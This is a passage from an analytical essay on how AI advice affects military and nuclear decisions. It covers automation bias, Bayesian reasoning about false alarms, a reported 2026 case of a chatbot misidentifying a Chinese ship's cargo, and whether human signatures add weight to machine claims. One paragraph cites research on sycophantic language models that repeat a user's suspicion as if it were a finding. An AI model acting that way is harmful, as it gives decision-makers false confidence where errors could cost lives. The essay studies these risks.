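But a small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession took risks that went against their training. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, reports a similar pattern among American national-security decision-makers, with education doing less to restrain those who held this belief. A nuclear command whose officers are careful on average could therefore still have a few whom AI makes reckless.

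The hesitation in that study was a reaction to an enemy's AI, so it isn't evidence that officers would distrust their own. Another of Whyte's articles, "Bolts from the blue", is more relevant. It uses two large simulations with military and policy professionals to compare a crisis without AI, one with AI as a decision-support tool and one where AI had authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, participants hesitated, were uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but when it was only an aid they behaved much as they would in a crisis without AI.

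An AI adviser did not make professionals reckless, which should somewhat reassure defenders of human review, but it did not make them noticeably more careful either. People were more cautious when a machine was making the decisions, which governments have promised not to allow. When AI advised and a human decided, as governments prefer, people seem to have behaved as usual. That may be sensible if the advice is good, but hesitation and requests for intelligence do not show whether anyone would have caught a wrong recommendation.

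### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

People who reason perfectly well can still find a false alarm much harder to dismiss in a crisis. Take a warning system, again with invented numbers, that detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real again depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability:

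P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × prior) / [0.99 × prior + 0.0001 × (1 − prior)]

| Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (tension) | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | about 99% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. An officer who hears the alarm on a calm day can correctly say that it is almost certainly false, but would need a very good reason to say so in a severe crisis.

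McDermott argues that overconfident people neglect prior probabilities. A leader who treated every alarm from this system as 99 percent certain would be right by luck in the severe crisis, so this bad habit could go unnoticed even when everyone was paying the most attention.

AI may also have helped to produce the prior. In the earlier example, intelligence software mistook a missile brigade's yearly exercise for launch preparations. Suppose that false report raised the president's estimate of the chance of attack that day from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and then the warning system gave a false alarm. The president would conclude that an attack was 99 percent likely. Without the false report, the same alarm would have raised the estimate to only about 50 percent.

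Nobody in this case has trusted the warning system too much. The president has correctly accounted for its accuracy and for the prior probability of an attack, but that prior is based on a mistake another machine made earlier in the week. Human analysts can also wrongly raise a prior. An experiment that tests people on one piece of advice at a time would miss the effect of the earlier mistake. *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that generative AI can change how people imagine and interpret possible futures as well as predict them.

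The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis. Real crises bring exercises, dispersing forces and perhaps cyberattacks, all of which can produce misleading signals. If false alarms occurred on one day in 100, an alarm in the severe crisis would have only about a 50 percent chance of being real. An officer would then have a reasonable argument for waiting, but only if they knew the higher rate in advance, and a system's published accuracy will usually come from calmer times.

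### People nobody has tested

None of these experiments gave wrong AI advice to a head of state, a national security adviser, a defence minister or a Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They also did not include serving officers from nuclear warning centres or launch crews, or the nuclear staffs of Russia, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. The Russian and Chinese participants in the aircraft survey were members of the public.

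Researchers have mostly tested the people they could reach. Participants in the survey on nuclear strikes against Iran, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports in full, came from an online platform. Kahn and colleagues defend using West Point cadets partly because the Army draws many of its future leaders from the academy. But cadets graduate as second lieutenants and won't advise a president for decades, if ever. The war-college officers whom Lushenko surveyed are much closer to that role, but they only gave ratings.

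Senior people could rely on AI advice more or less than these groups did. They have more experience, which reduced reliance among the pathologists, but they have also spent their careers acting on what their staff told them. McDermott expects leaders with few institutional limits on their power to trust their instincts over abstract data and to surround themselves with loyalists. Such a leader might dismiss a machine's warning, or might readily accept one that confirmed an existing suspicion, with no adviser willing to object.

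*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), a workshop report from the European Leadership Network, describes the effect of new technologies on nuclear decisions as a neglected area. The closest public equivalent to testing a president is a test of 113 people, most of them without relevant expertise, who had under two minutes to read 25 indicators. Some governments may have tested their own leaders in secret exercises.

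## Whether the decision-maker has evidence the machine did not shape

Most participants in the experiments on AI advice could only accept or reject it, while officials in a real crisis can also look for more information. In spring 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship had almost led to an armed boarding before anyone seems to have looked for more information.

### The report on the Chinese ship

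Lillis and Cohen revealed the case on CNN on 18 September 2026. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

The claim came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's story, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Two other summaries, Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept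 of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, also attribute this second use of AI to CNN.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the relevant part of CNN's story, in which four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. According to The Maritime Executive, they halted the operation and the ship continued on its voyage.

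All of CNN's sources were anonymous. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters whose intelligence the analyst had used, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. Three senior Democratic senators then asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. But their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), relies on "a public report" and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination". The senators and the other news outlets were repeating CNN's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

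Much about the case is still unknown:

- CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and did not report where it was going.
- The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one.
- Nobody has published the analyst's questions or the chatbot's answers.
- The number of people who read the report before the military acted on it is not public, and neither is whether any of them objected.
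- CNN's sources did not explain what made officials look more closely, or how they established that the cargo was something else.

Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, depending on how reliable the chatbot had been on earlier questions and what the analyst did to check this answer. The account does show a commission error, because people acted on wrong machine advice.

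### Why the report got through, and why it then failed

Defenders and critics of human judgment can both cite these events because they have different actions in mind. The analyst passed on the machine's mistaken claim and commanders built an operation around it, so the error did influence the decision to send up aircraft. But people found the mistake before anyone boarded the ship. The false alarm of June 1980 likewise led crews to start their engines but not to launch.

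The officials who "dug deeper" and stopped the claim seem to have asked how the analyst knew that the ship was carrying nuclear components. Commanders who had read the claim would naturally ask how to stop the ship. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the officials who stopped the claim were cleverer or more senior than the people who let it through. Schuler writes that they took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, which would have led them to the manifest or the intercepts, neither of which the chatbot had written.

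This is partly inference, but it fits what they found, which was that a chatbot had helped to write the report and had misidentified the ship's cargo. The first discovery alone would have been a reason to ignore the report and return to whatever they had believed about the ship before, but it would not have shown that the report was false. They needed other information about the cargo to show that.

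It is less clear why they looked when they did. The military may routinely re-examine the intelligence before an armed boarding, in which case the procedure worked, but late. Or one officer may have had doubts and happened to ask. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no joint guidelines for catching them. That makes a chance discovery somewhat more likely, but it doesn't rule out a routine check in this operation.

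We can't tell from this case how often people catch such errors, because reporters are most likely to hear about a mistake if it nearly causes something dramatic. They are unlikely to hear about an analyst who rejects a chatbot's bad answer within a minute, or a wrong answer that only makes an official slightly more suspicious of China.

Analysts have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors, who included American experts, did not find the chemicals. The accusation was as wrong as the one in 2026 and did diplomatic damage, but the United States waited for inspectors to open the containers.

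### When a second reader adds protection

Suppose a commander has a report in hand and then learns that a reviewer has approved it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true become

P(true | report, approval) / P(false | report, approval) = [P(true | report) / P(false | report)] × [P(approval | report, true) / P(approval | report, false)]

The last fraction measures how much the reviewer's approval changes the odds. If the reviewer only reads the report, the fraction is 1, because the reviewer would react to the same words in the same way whether the containers held centrifuge parts or washing machines. The approval therefore doesn't change the odds, and ten such approvals wouldn't either.

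Now suppose the reviewer calls someone who watched the ship being loaded, and as a result approves 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. The fraction is then 90/10, or 9. If the odds were even before the call, an approval makes them 9 to 1 in favour of the claim, and a rejection makes them 9 to 1 against.

A reviewer can't get the same benefit just by being strict. Rejecting half of all reports without looking anything up stops half of the false ones but also half of the true ones, so the fraction is still 1.

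A reviewer adds protection only by using *independent evidence*, which here means information that bears on the same question and that the machine did not produce, select or frame.

The formula assumes that the commander has understood everything in the report, but real readers miss things. A second reader may notice that two paragraphs contradict each other, or may know that a ship of that class could not carry the cargo described. That knowledge of ships is also independent evidence, because it did not come from the machine. Petrov's idea of what an American attack would look like protected him in the same way. Rereading can therefore help, but only as far as the reader notices or knows something that earlier readers didn't.

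Evidence can also be more or less independent of the machine. The table lists some checks that officials might have made on the ship, though nobody has said which ones they used.

| What the reviewer consults | The chatbot's influence on it | What the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The finished report | Produced the conclusion and the format | Contradictions, or claims that clash with what the reader knows |
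| The intercepts that the chatbot relied on | Selected them | A misreading of those intercepts, but not evidence the chatbot had left out |
| The full manifest | None | A misreading of the manifest, but not a false entry by a smuggler |
| Someone who saw the ship being loaded | None | A misreading or a false entry, if the witness is honest |
| The cargo itself | None | Almost any mistake about what is on board |

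The last check is the most reliable, but for the United States it might have meant boarding the ship, the risk that the review should have prevented. Leaders are even less able to make a final check before a nuclear strike, because they can't open the silo to see whether the other side was about to launch.

Evidence can also lose its independence over time, as people quote and file a false report. Ynet describes the chatbot as drawing on intelligence stored in government databases. If the report on the ship entered one of them, a second analyst who asked a chatbot about the same ship a week later might receive the first analyst's claim as apparent confirmation. The two documents would have different authors and dates but the same source. A reviewer therefore has to check where the second document's evidence came from, as well as whether it agrees with the first.

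The person asking the question can cause a similar problem. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper on "sycophantic" AI, which found that the way language models talk gives users false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship might ask whether its cargo could be meant for a weapons programme. If the chatbot gives reasons why it could, its answer repeats the analyst's suspicion as if it were a finding. Whether this happened with the Chinese ship depends on what the analyst typed.

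### Three reviewers, with and without their own evidence

The number of reviewers matters much less than whether each of them checks. Suppose three people review a wrong claim in turn, and each would pass it 8.3 percent of the time. That figure is borrowed from the West Point cadets who followed wrong AI advice about aircraft. Nobody has measured the rate for intelligence reports. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three pass the claim is

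0.083 × 0.083 × 0.083 ≈ 0.0006

That is about 0.06 percent, or one wrong claim in 1,750. But suppose the second and third reviewers see the first one's signature, assume that the checking is done, and pass 80 percent of the wrong claims that reach them. The 80 percent is invented. The chance is then

0.083 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.053

About 5.3 percent of wrong claims now get through. The report carries three signatures in both cases, but about 93 times as many errors reach the decision-maker in the second. Adding more reviewers of this kind is inefficient, because it would take about eleven people who each pass 80 percent of wrong claims to match one person who passes 8.3 percent.

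The 80 percent is invented, so the table below shows other values too. It assumes that the second and third reviewers sometimes approve a claim because of the earlier signature, and otherwise check it as well as the first reviewer did. A pass rate of 80 percent corresponds to trusting the signature about 78 percent of the time.

| How often the later reviewers simply trust the signature | Wrong claims that pass all three |
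|---|---|
| Never | 0.06% |
| 10% of the time | 0.25% |
| 50% of the time | 2.4% |
| 78% of the time | 5.3% |
| Always | 8.3% |

Reviewers who trust the signature just one time in ten let through more than four times as many errors as reviewers who never trust it.

The 0.06 percent is probably too low even for reviewers who never see each other's signatures, because some wrong claims are more convincing than others. In an extreme case, 8.3 percent of wrong claims might fool every reviewer and the rest none. Three reviewers together, or thirty, would then pass the same 8.3 percent as one reviewer. Reviewers therefore need different evidence as well as separation, so that a claim that looks convincing in the intercepts can still look wrong in the manifest.

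The figure borrowed from the cadets also overstates how well people who only read reports would perform. The cadets could see the aircraft for themselves, so they had independent evidence. A commander who receives a finished report on a ship has none unless someone collects it.

### Why people often can't check

Secrecy is one obstacle. Intelligence services limit who can see an intercept or learn an informant's name, because a leak could end the access or get the informant killed. Many readers of a report are therefore not allowed to see what it is based on. Secrecy can also hide that two reports share a source. If both describe the source only as "a person with good access", a reader may count one informant twice. A president can ask to see almost anything, but has to know that there is something worth asking for. The president may also need an expert to explain a raw intercept.

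Another obstacle is the number of targets to check. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, in the Iran war, AI tools sifted satellite and signals data far faster than people could and flagged possible targets. Military Times reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, during which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work. Finishing within a day would require about 42 people, each working a 12-hour shift.

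Forty-two people are not many for the US military, so the volume of targets does not by itself make checking impossible. But those people would need targeting skills. General Shanahan, quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, describes targeting as a career field that declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and he could barely find people for these jobs even in 2017. He still thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

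The strike on the school in Minab supports him. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which did not show the school. According to The Decoder, the military had missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school. If so, independent evidence existed, and someone could have looked for it before the war, when they had more than minutes to do so. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing who attribute the error to people. Even so, AI may have made the error harder to catch, since a faster targeting process leaves less time to find an old note. Military Times reports that those asking whether a human verified the target were still waiting for an official explanation.

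People may also check less than they could. Defense One describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If analysts behave the same way, more time alone would not make them open the manifest.

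Deadlines are sometimes less strict than they feel. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles in a day. Unless the ship was about to reach port, American forces could probably have followed it, as they had followed the *Yinhe*, while somebody spent a day checking the manifest. But a president facing a report of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. No one can re-examine a long intelligence assessment in that time, and even finding the right analyst to call could take most of it.

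A missile warning can be checked faster than many intelligence assessments. If missiles are in the air, radar should detect them within minutes, and an officer can call the radar site directly, as the NORAD officers did in 1979. If analysts predict that a brigade will launch within 48 hours, the only conclusive way to find out is to wait. If they conclude that an adversary's leader has decided on war, there may be no document recording the decision, and only a small circle may know of it. Even physical evidence may not settle the question. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies had samples of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying for ordinary rockets, and still disagreed about whether the tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges.

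A ship's cargo is relatively easy to check because it is physical and has paperwork, yet officials still came close to boarding before they found the mistake. Claims about an adversary's intentions are harder to check and would matter more in a nuclear crisis that developed over days. Leaders would have more time to question these claims than they would a radar warning, but they might find little to consult except other assessments, some of which may have come from the same software.

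## Whether a human signature gives machine advice more weight

Someone who cannot check a claim can still judge it by who signed it. The false report on the Chinese ship reached commanders in the format of a standard intelligence report, and officials learned only later that a chatbot had helped write it. This was laundering if commanders took the claim more seriously because it looked like an analyst's own work, but only relay if they would have prepared the same operation after reading the claim marked as chatbot output.

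A human signature might have three effects. It might make the next reader more likely to believe a machine's claim, satisfy a rule that a person has to approve something, or change who gets blamed if the claim is wrong. An officer's name could have any one of these effects without the others, though critics of human review often treat them as one. Researchers have tested belief and blame, with mixed results, but have hardly tested the effect of rules.

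### Believing that a person is in the loop

In *Learning to trust Skynet*, Whyte (2023) ran two experiments on how people judge AI input when making decisions in a cyber conflict. Respondents with technical expertise were better at judging whether an input was useful and credible, which Whyte takes as a sign that training can overcome bias. But this advantage shrank when respondents believed a person was involved in the process, even though AI was still supplying input. The same belief made them more willing to act on less information.

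The weaker effect of expertise may be the more worrying result, since a command counts on its experts to notice a bad input. Acting on less information can be reasonable if the person in the loop really has checked something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander starts out thinking the odds of an attack are 1 to 8 and will act only at 8 to 1, and that each independent report of an attack doubles the odds. The commander needs six reports, because

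(1/8) × 2⁶ = 8

Now suppose the commander believes that an officer has verified the warning, and treats this as worth two reports. Four reports are then enough. But if the officer only forwarded the warning, the true odds at that point are

(1/8) × 2⁴ = 2

The commander thinks the chance of an attack is 89 percent when it is really 67 percent.

Whyte's respondents seem to have given AI advice somewhat more weight when a person was in the loop. His later simulations are consistent with this, since professionals became more cautious only when AI was in charge. According to the VCU Wilder School, Whyte explains behaviour in crises involving new technology by accumulating uncertainty about what the technology can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. Putting a person in charge settles who is in command and perhaps who is responsible. People may also worry less about whether the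 software works, even though a person being in charge is no evidence that it does.

Members of the public can react similarly. In *In AI We Trust* (2019), participants who read about an AI making a decision trusted it more if people had trained it. If a human made the decision, the AI's training no longer mattered to them. The researchers concluded that trust rises only if a person is involved somewhere in the process. That is a loose standard, because it can be met by someone who trained the model long before a warning arrives and knows nothing about that warning.

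None of this tests whether a human signature gives machine advice more weight. Knowing that a person was involved at some point is vaguer than reading a named officer's assessment, and a willingness to act on less information isn't a measure of how often people act on false claims.

### An analyst without a name or a rank

The aircraft studies come closer to testing this, because participants received the same kind of advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Someone who reads AI advice under a human signature also believes it came from a person, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the signature adds authority. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answer in 6.5 percent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human adviser. For members of the public of similar age and education, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent.

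Both cadets and the public switched slightly less often when the adviser was labelled human, though neither difference was statistically significant. If people generally gave extra weight to human sources, they should have switched more often. If the rounds are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the human label is roughly −2.5 to +1.7 percentage points for cadets, with about 1,040 rounds for each kind of adviser, and about −2.6 to +0.6 for the public. It therefore looks unlikely that people generally gave human advice much more weight in this task, although an increase of 1.7 points would still mean about a quarter more switching among cadets.

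In the full survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched most often when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training. But when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. They may have expected a partly trained person to make more mistakes than partly tested software.

People who got every practice round right switched about 20 percent of the time when advised by a well-tested AI and about 24 percent when advised by a well-trained human. The rate for the human adviser was the same as among people who had done badly in practice, so being good at the task made people less dependent on software but not on a well-qualified person. This resembles Whyte's finding that a human presence weakened the benefit of expertise. The difference of about 4 points is suggestive at best, because it comes from a comparison of subgroups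 and covers right and wrong advice together.

The adviser in these studies was only "a human analyst", with no name, rank or unit. Participants who ignored the analyst were not contradicting a superior and would never have to explain themselves. A general's signature suggests that a staff has checked the claim, perhaps against secret sources the reader has never seen. An intelligence agency's assessment suggests that many people have agreed on it. A cadet's indifference to an anonymous analyst can't show how a president would treat advice from a general or an intelligence agency.

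In the Israeli experiments, soldiers preferred human officers to the AI system, which is the best military evidence that hiding a machine label could matter. According to the abstract that Schneier reprints, the aversion to AI was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage. If that pattern extends to nuclear weapons, people would distrust labelled AI advice most in the decisions with the worst consequences, and removing the label would make the biggest difference there. The soldiers' preference disappeared when they had more detail, but a president's daily summary may offer very little.

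### Hiding the machine or adding a reviewer

An officer who signs an AI-written assessment as their own changes two things at once. The reader learns that a person stands behind the claim and doesn't learn that a machine produced it. Added authority is therefore the sum of two effects:

*Adding a reviewer* = P(act | reader knows of AI and reviewer) − P(act | reader knows of AI only)

*Hiding the machine* = P(act | reader knows of reviewer only) − P(act | reader knows of AI and reviewer)

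In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical answers to medical questions to 1,050 people in one study and 1,230 in another. In each study, a third of the participants believed the answers came from a doctor, a third from an AI chatbot, and a third from a doctor and an AI working together. ChatGPT had written all the answers, and a doctor had edited them.

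People rated the answers as more reliable when they believed a doctor alone had written them. The difference was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations in the first study. In the second study, they were also more willing to follow the doctor's advice. But reliability ratings did not differ between answers attributed to a chatbot alone and those attributed to a chatbot with a doctor reviewing them. The doctor's advantage in reliability appeared only when people believed no AI was involved.

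Whyte's result suggests the opposite, because his respondents knew that AI was supplying input and still relaxed when they believed a person was involved. The settings may explain the difference. Reis and colleagues asked people to imagine someone else's medical problem, where warmth and care matter, and to rate empathy along with reliability. Officers dealing with a cyberattack have other priorities. The disagreement matters because an honest label would remove the extra weight of a human signature only if that weight comes from hiding the AI's role.

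Naming a human author added even less weight to political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support was about 1 point higher with the human label than with the AI label (confidence interval −0.8 to +2.9), and practically the same with no label as with the AI label.

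About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the null result wasn't due to people missing the label. Older participants moved about 3 points less when the argument carried an AI label than when it carried a human one, which could matter here because presidents and their senior advisers are rarely young. But the researchers had chosen issues on which few people had firm views, and no one had to act on the argument.

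In other studies, people preferred the machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, including when they made numerical estimates about an image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated diagnostic advice higher in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. All the advice in that study was correct, so it did not test how doctors respond to errors. Still, a warning officer who thinks of missile tracking as a job for computers might react as these doctors did, and give a claim less weight if a human had signed it.

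A message's content may also matter more than its source. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people considered a licensed nurse more credible than an AI, but that this effect was modest compared with the effect of whether the advice matched their intuitions. People found intuitive advice more credible, particularly when the risks were high. A leader who already expects an attack might therefore believe a warning of one whether or not a general has signed it.

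Laundering concerns wrong advice, and labels may affect true and false claims differently. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people social media posts about science, with and without a notice that AI had generated them. According to The Debrief, the notice made false content seem more credible and correct content less credible. These results suggest that hiding the machine's role would make a false claim slightly less convincing, the opposite of laundering. Such posts differ greatly from intelligence reports, but the findings of an experiment that uses only true claims still might not apply to false ones.

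These studies don't support the idea that advice generally carries more weight when it is attributed to a human. They don't rule out such an effect when the person has strong credentials or when a decision could kill many people.

### Getting a report into circulation

Nearly all of these experiments put the text directly in front of the reader. In an organisation, someone first has to send it there, and a signature may matter more at that stage than in the reader's mind. The chance that a claim leads to action is roughly

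P(action) = P(claim reaches the decision-maker) × P(decision-maker acts | claim arrives)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 raw chatbot answers and 60 in 100 signed reports reach a commander, who acts on 30 percent of the claims received, whatever their label. A wrong claim then leads to action 0.3 percent of the time as a chatbot answer and 18 percent of the time as a signed report. The signature makes action sixty times more likely, but an experiment that gave the commander both versions would show no added authority, because both would already have reached the commander.

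The standard format may have helped the report on the Chinese ship in this way. A screenshot of a chatbot conversation would probably not have been passed on as far, but this is a guess, since no one has published the rules the report had to meet.

The evidence on human oversight rules comes mostly from how they are worded. Depp and Scharre, who question the American pledge, and Green, who surveyed oversight policies, suggest that a person can satisfy such a rule without checking much, but none of them measured how much further a machine's claim is passed on once an official has signed it. An organisation could use its own records to compare how far signed and unsigned AI outputs are passed on.

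### Who gets the blame

Blame could give people a reason to approve machine advice they doubt. An official might expect to shift blame onto the machine (agency laundering), or might fear having to take the blame for it (becoming a moral crumple zone). The experiments on blame mostly asked members of the public to judge officials in civilian cases.

In *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, participants judged apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had provided input. Input from a human adviser reduced perceived responsibility by about as much, even though participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in such matters.

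Two other studies did not find that using an algorithm protects decision-makers from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, began with the concern that officials will rely on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from them. Their two survey experiments about judges, run on three representative American samples, did not support the hypothesised effect. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

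Handing over a decision entirely may be a better way to avoid blame than approving a machine's advice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated it to another person. But nuclear-armed states have promised to keep the decision with people, so the finding applies less well to a president who approves advice. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) included military cases in three studies with 628 participants, but the human and the machine in its scenarios acted independently.

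None of these studies tested an officer who signs a machine's assessment and conceals where it came from. Such an officer cannot blame the machine if the assessment is wrong, at least until someone discovers its role. The wish to persuade therefore conflicts with the wish to avoid blame, since an officer who wants an excuse has a reason to mention the software.

People have a short-term incentive to conceal AI use. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 points on average when AI was not mentioned, 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis, and 3.66 even when the doctor used it for administration. Readers may not notice the concealment. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long et al. (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people, who did not suspect undisclosed AI involvement in well-written messages.

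However, hiding AI use damages trust if people find out. Long et al. found that disclosing AI use at the start made a message less credible but protected the institution's reputation, while revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), with 997 participants, found no significant loss of credibility from an AI byline but a clear loss when readers later learned that AI use had been concealed. An analyst who expects no one to check might still decide that hiding the chatbot is worth the risk.

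### An experiment with a chain of officers

No published experiment seems to have passed the same machine advice through a chain of officers both with and without a label showing that it came from a machine. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments to study a related question, whether a military's own procedures can lead its personnel to trust AI too much. A similar design could directly test whether machine advice carries more weight once a human has signed it.

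An experiment of this kind might have an analyst, a staff officer and a commander handle the same AI-written warning in turn. The researchers would make the warning false in half of these three-person chains and true in the rest, and randomly assign each commander to one of four groups.

| What the commander receives | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The raw situation and no warning | The baseline |
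| The warning, labelled as AI output | Transmission, compared with no warning |
| The same warning with the AI label and a named officer's signature | The effect of adding a reviewer |
| The same warning with the signature and no mention of AI | The effect of hiding the machine |

The researchers would attach the signature at random, so it would not be evidence that the warning was true, and any extra weight commanders gave it would be unjustified. The researchers could vary the signer from an unknown analyst to a general to test whether rank explains why the aircraft studies found no extra weight. They could also test whether commanders ask for more information less often when a warning is signed, as Whyte's results suggest.

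A separate set of chains should let the first two officers rewrite the warning as they like. That would show how often they drop the AI label or the caveats without being told to, and how often one of them stops a false warning before the commander sees it.

Such an experiment would need many officers. In the invented example at the start, 40 percent of officers acted on a labelled AI warning and 55 percent on a signed one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 170 three-person chains in each of two groups, or about 1,020 people. The Israeli study recruited almost twice as many. But if the signature raised the rate only from 40 to 45 percent, the same comparison would take more than 9,000 people. Scripting the first two officers' parts would cut these numbers by two-thirds, but the researchers would then not learn what real officers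 remove from a warning before they sign it.

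## Which measures make human review stronger

Researchers have already tested several remedies on other kinds of advice, so a command can try to reduce the number of wrong machine claims that reach its leaders before anyone runs an experiment with chains of officers. In a 2024 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues group the causes of automation bias under the user, the technical design and the organisation. A command can intervene in any of the three. The table lists the effects it might hope for.

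| Measure | What it changes | Effect on transmission | Effect on added authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against overconfidence | The person | Lower if people doubt the advice, higher if they doubt only themselves | Little |
| Recording one's own judgment first | The interface | Lower | Lower if later readers see the record |
| Showing uncertainty | The interface | Lower | Little |
| Explaining the advice | The interface | Lower or higher | Little |
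| A second team without the AI product | The organisation | Lower | Lower if its dissent reaches the reader |
| Disclosing AI use | The organisation | Uncertain | Lower |
| Authority to delay | The organisation | Lower if the time brings new evidence | Little |
| Rules that don't tell staff to defer | The organisation | Lower | Little |

A measure that makes people reject more wrong advice is not always an improvement, because they may also reject more right advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. When AI advice wrongly contradicted people's first answer, they followed it about 20 percent of the time. When it rightly contradicted them, they followed it 34 percent of the time. Suppose a new rule halved both figures, to 10 and 17 percent. People would accept fewer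 of the AI's errors, but only because they had become warier of all its advice, and they would be no better at recognising bad advice. A better measure would make people follow wrong advice less often without making them follow right advice less often.

### Training people to be less certain

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest test of relevant training on security officials, though it did not involve AI. Friedman asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. The participants were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

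Friedman had 689 randomly chosen officials first spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read this. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. The improvement was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large for two minutes of reading. But answering "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.250, better than either group's average.

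About 91 percent of the gain came from officials giving more cautious answers. The average distance between their answers and 50 percent fell from 28 to 23 points, which is like moving an answer from 78 percent to 73. No one received AI advice and each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the training would help officials faced with a wrong machine warning or how long its effect would last.

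One reason to be careful about applying it to nuclear warnings is that moving towards 50 percent is a bad idea when the event is very rare. In the earlier example of a false alarm on a calm day, the chance of a real attack was about 1 percent. Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to consider a chance closer to 40 percent than to 10. That may be sensible for a hunch about world politics, but an officer who adjusted the 1 percent this way would give nearly even odds to an attack that is almost certainly not happening.

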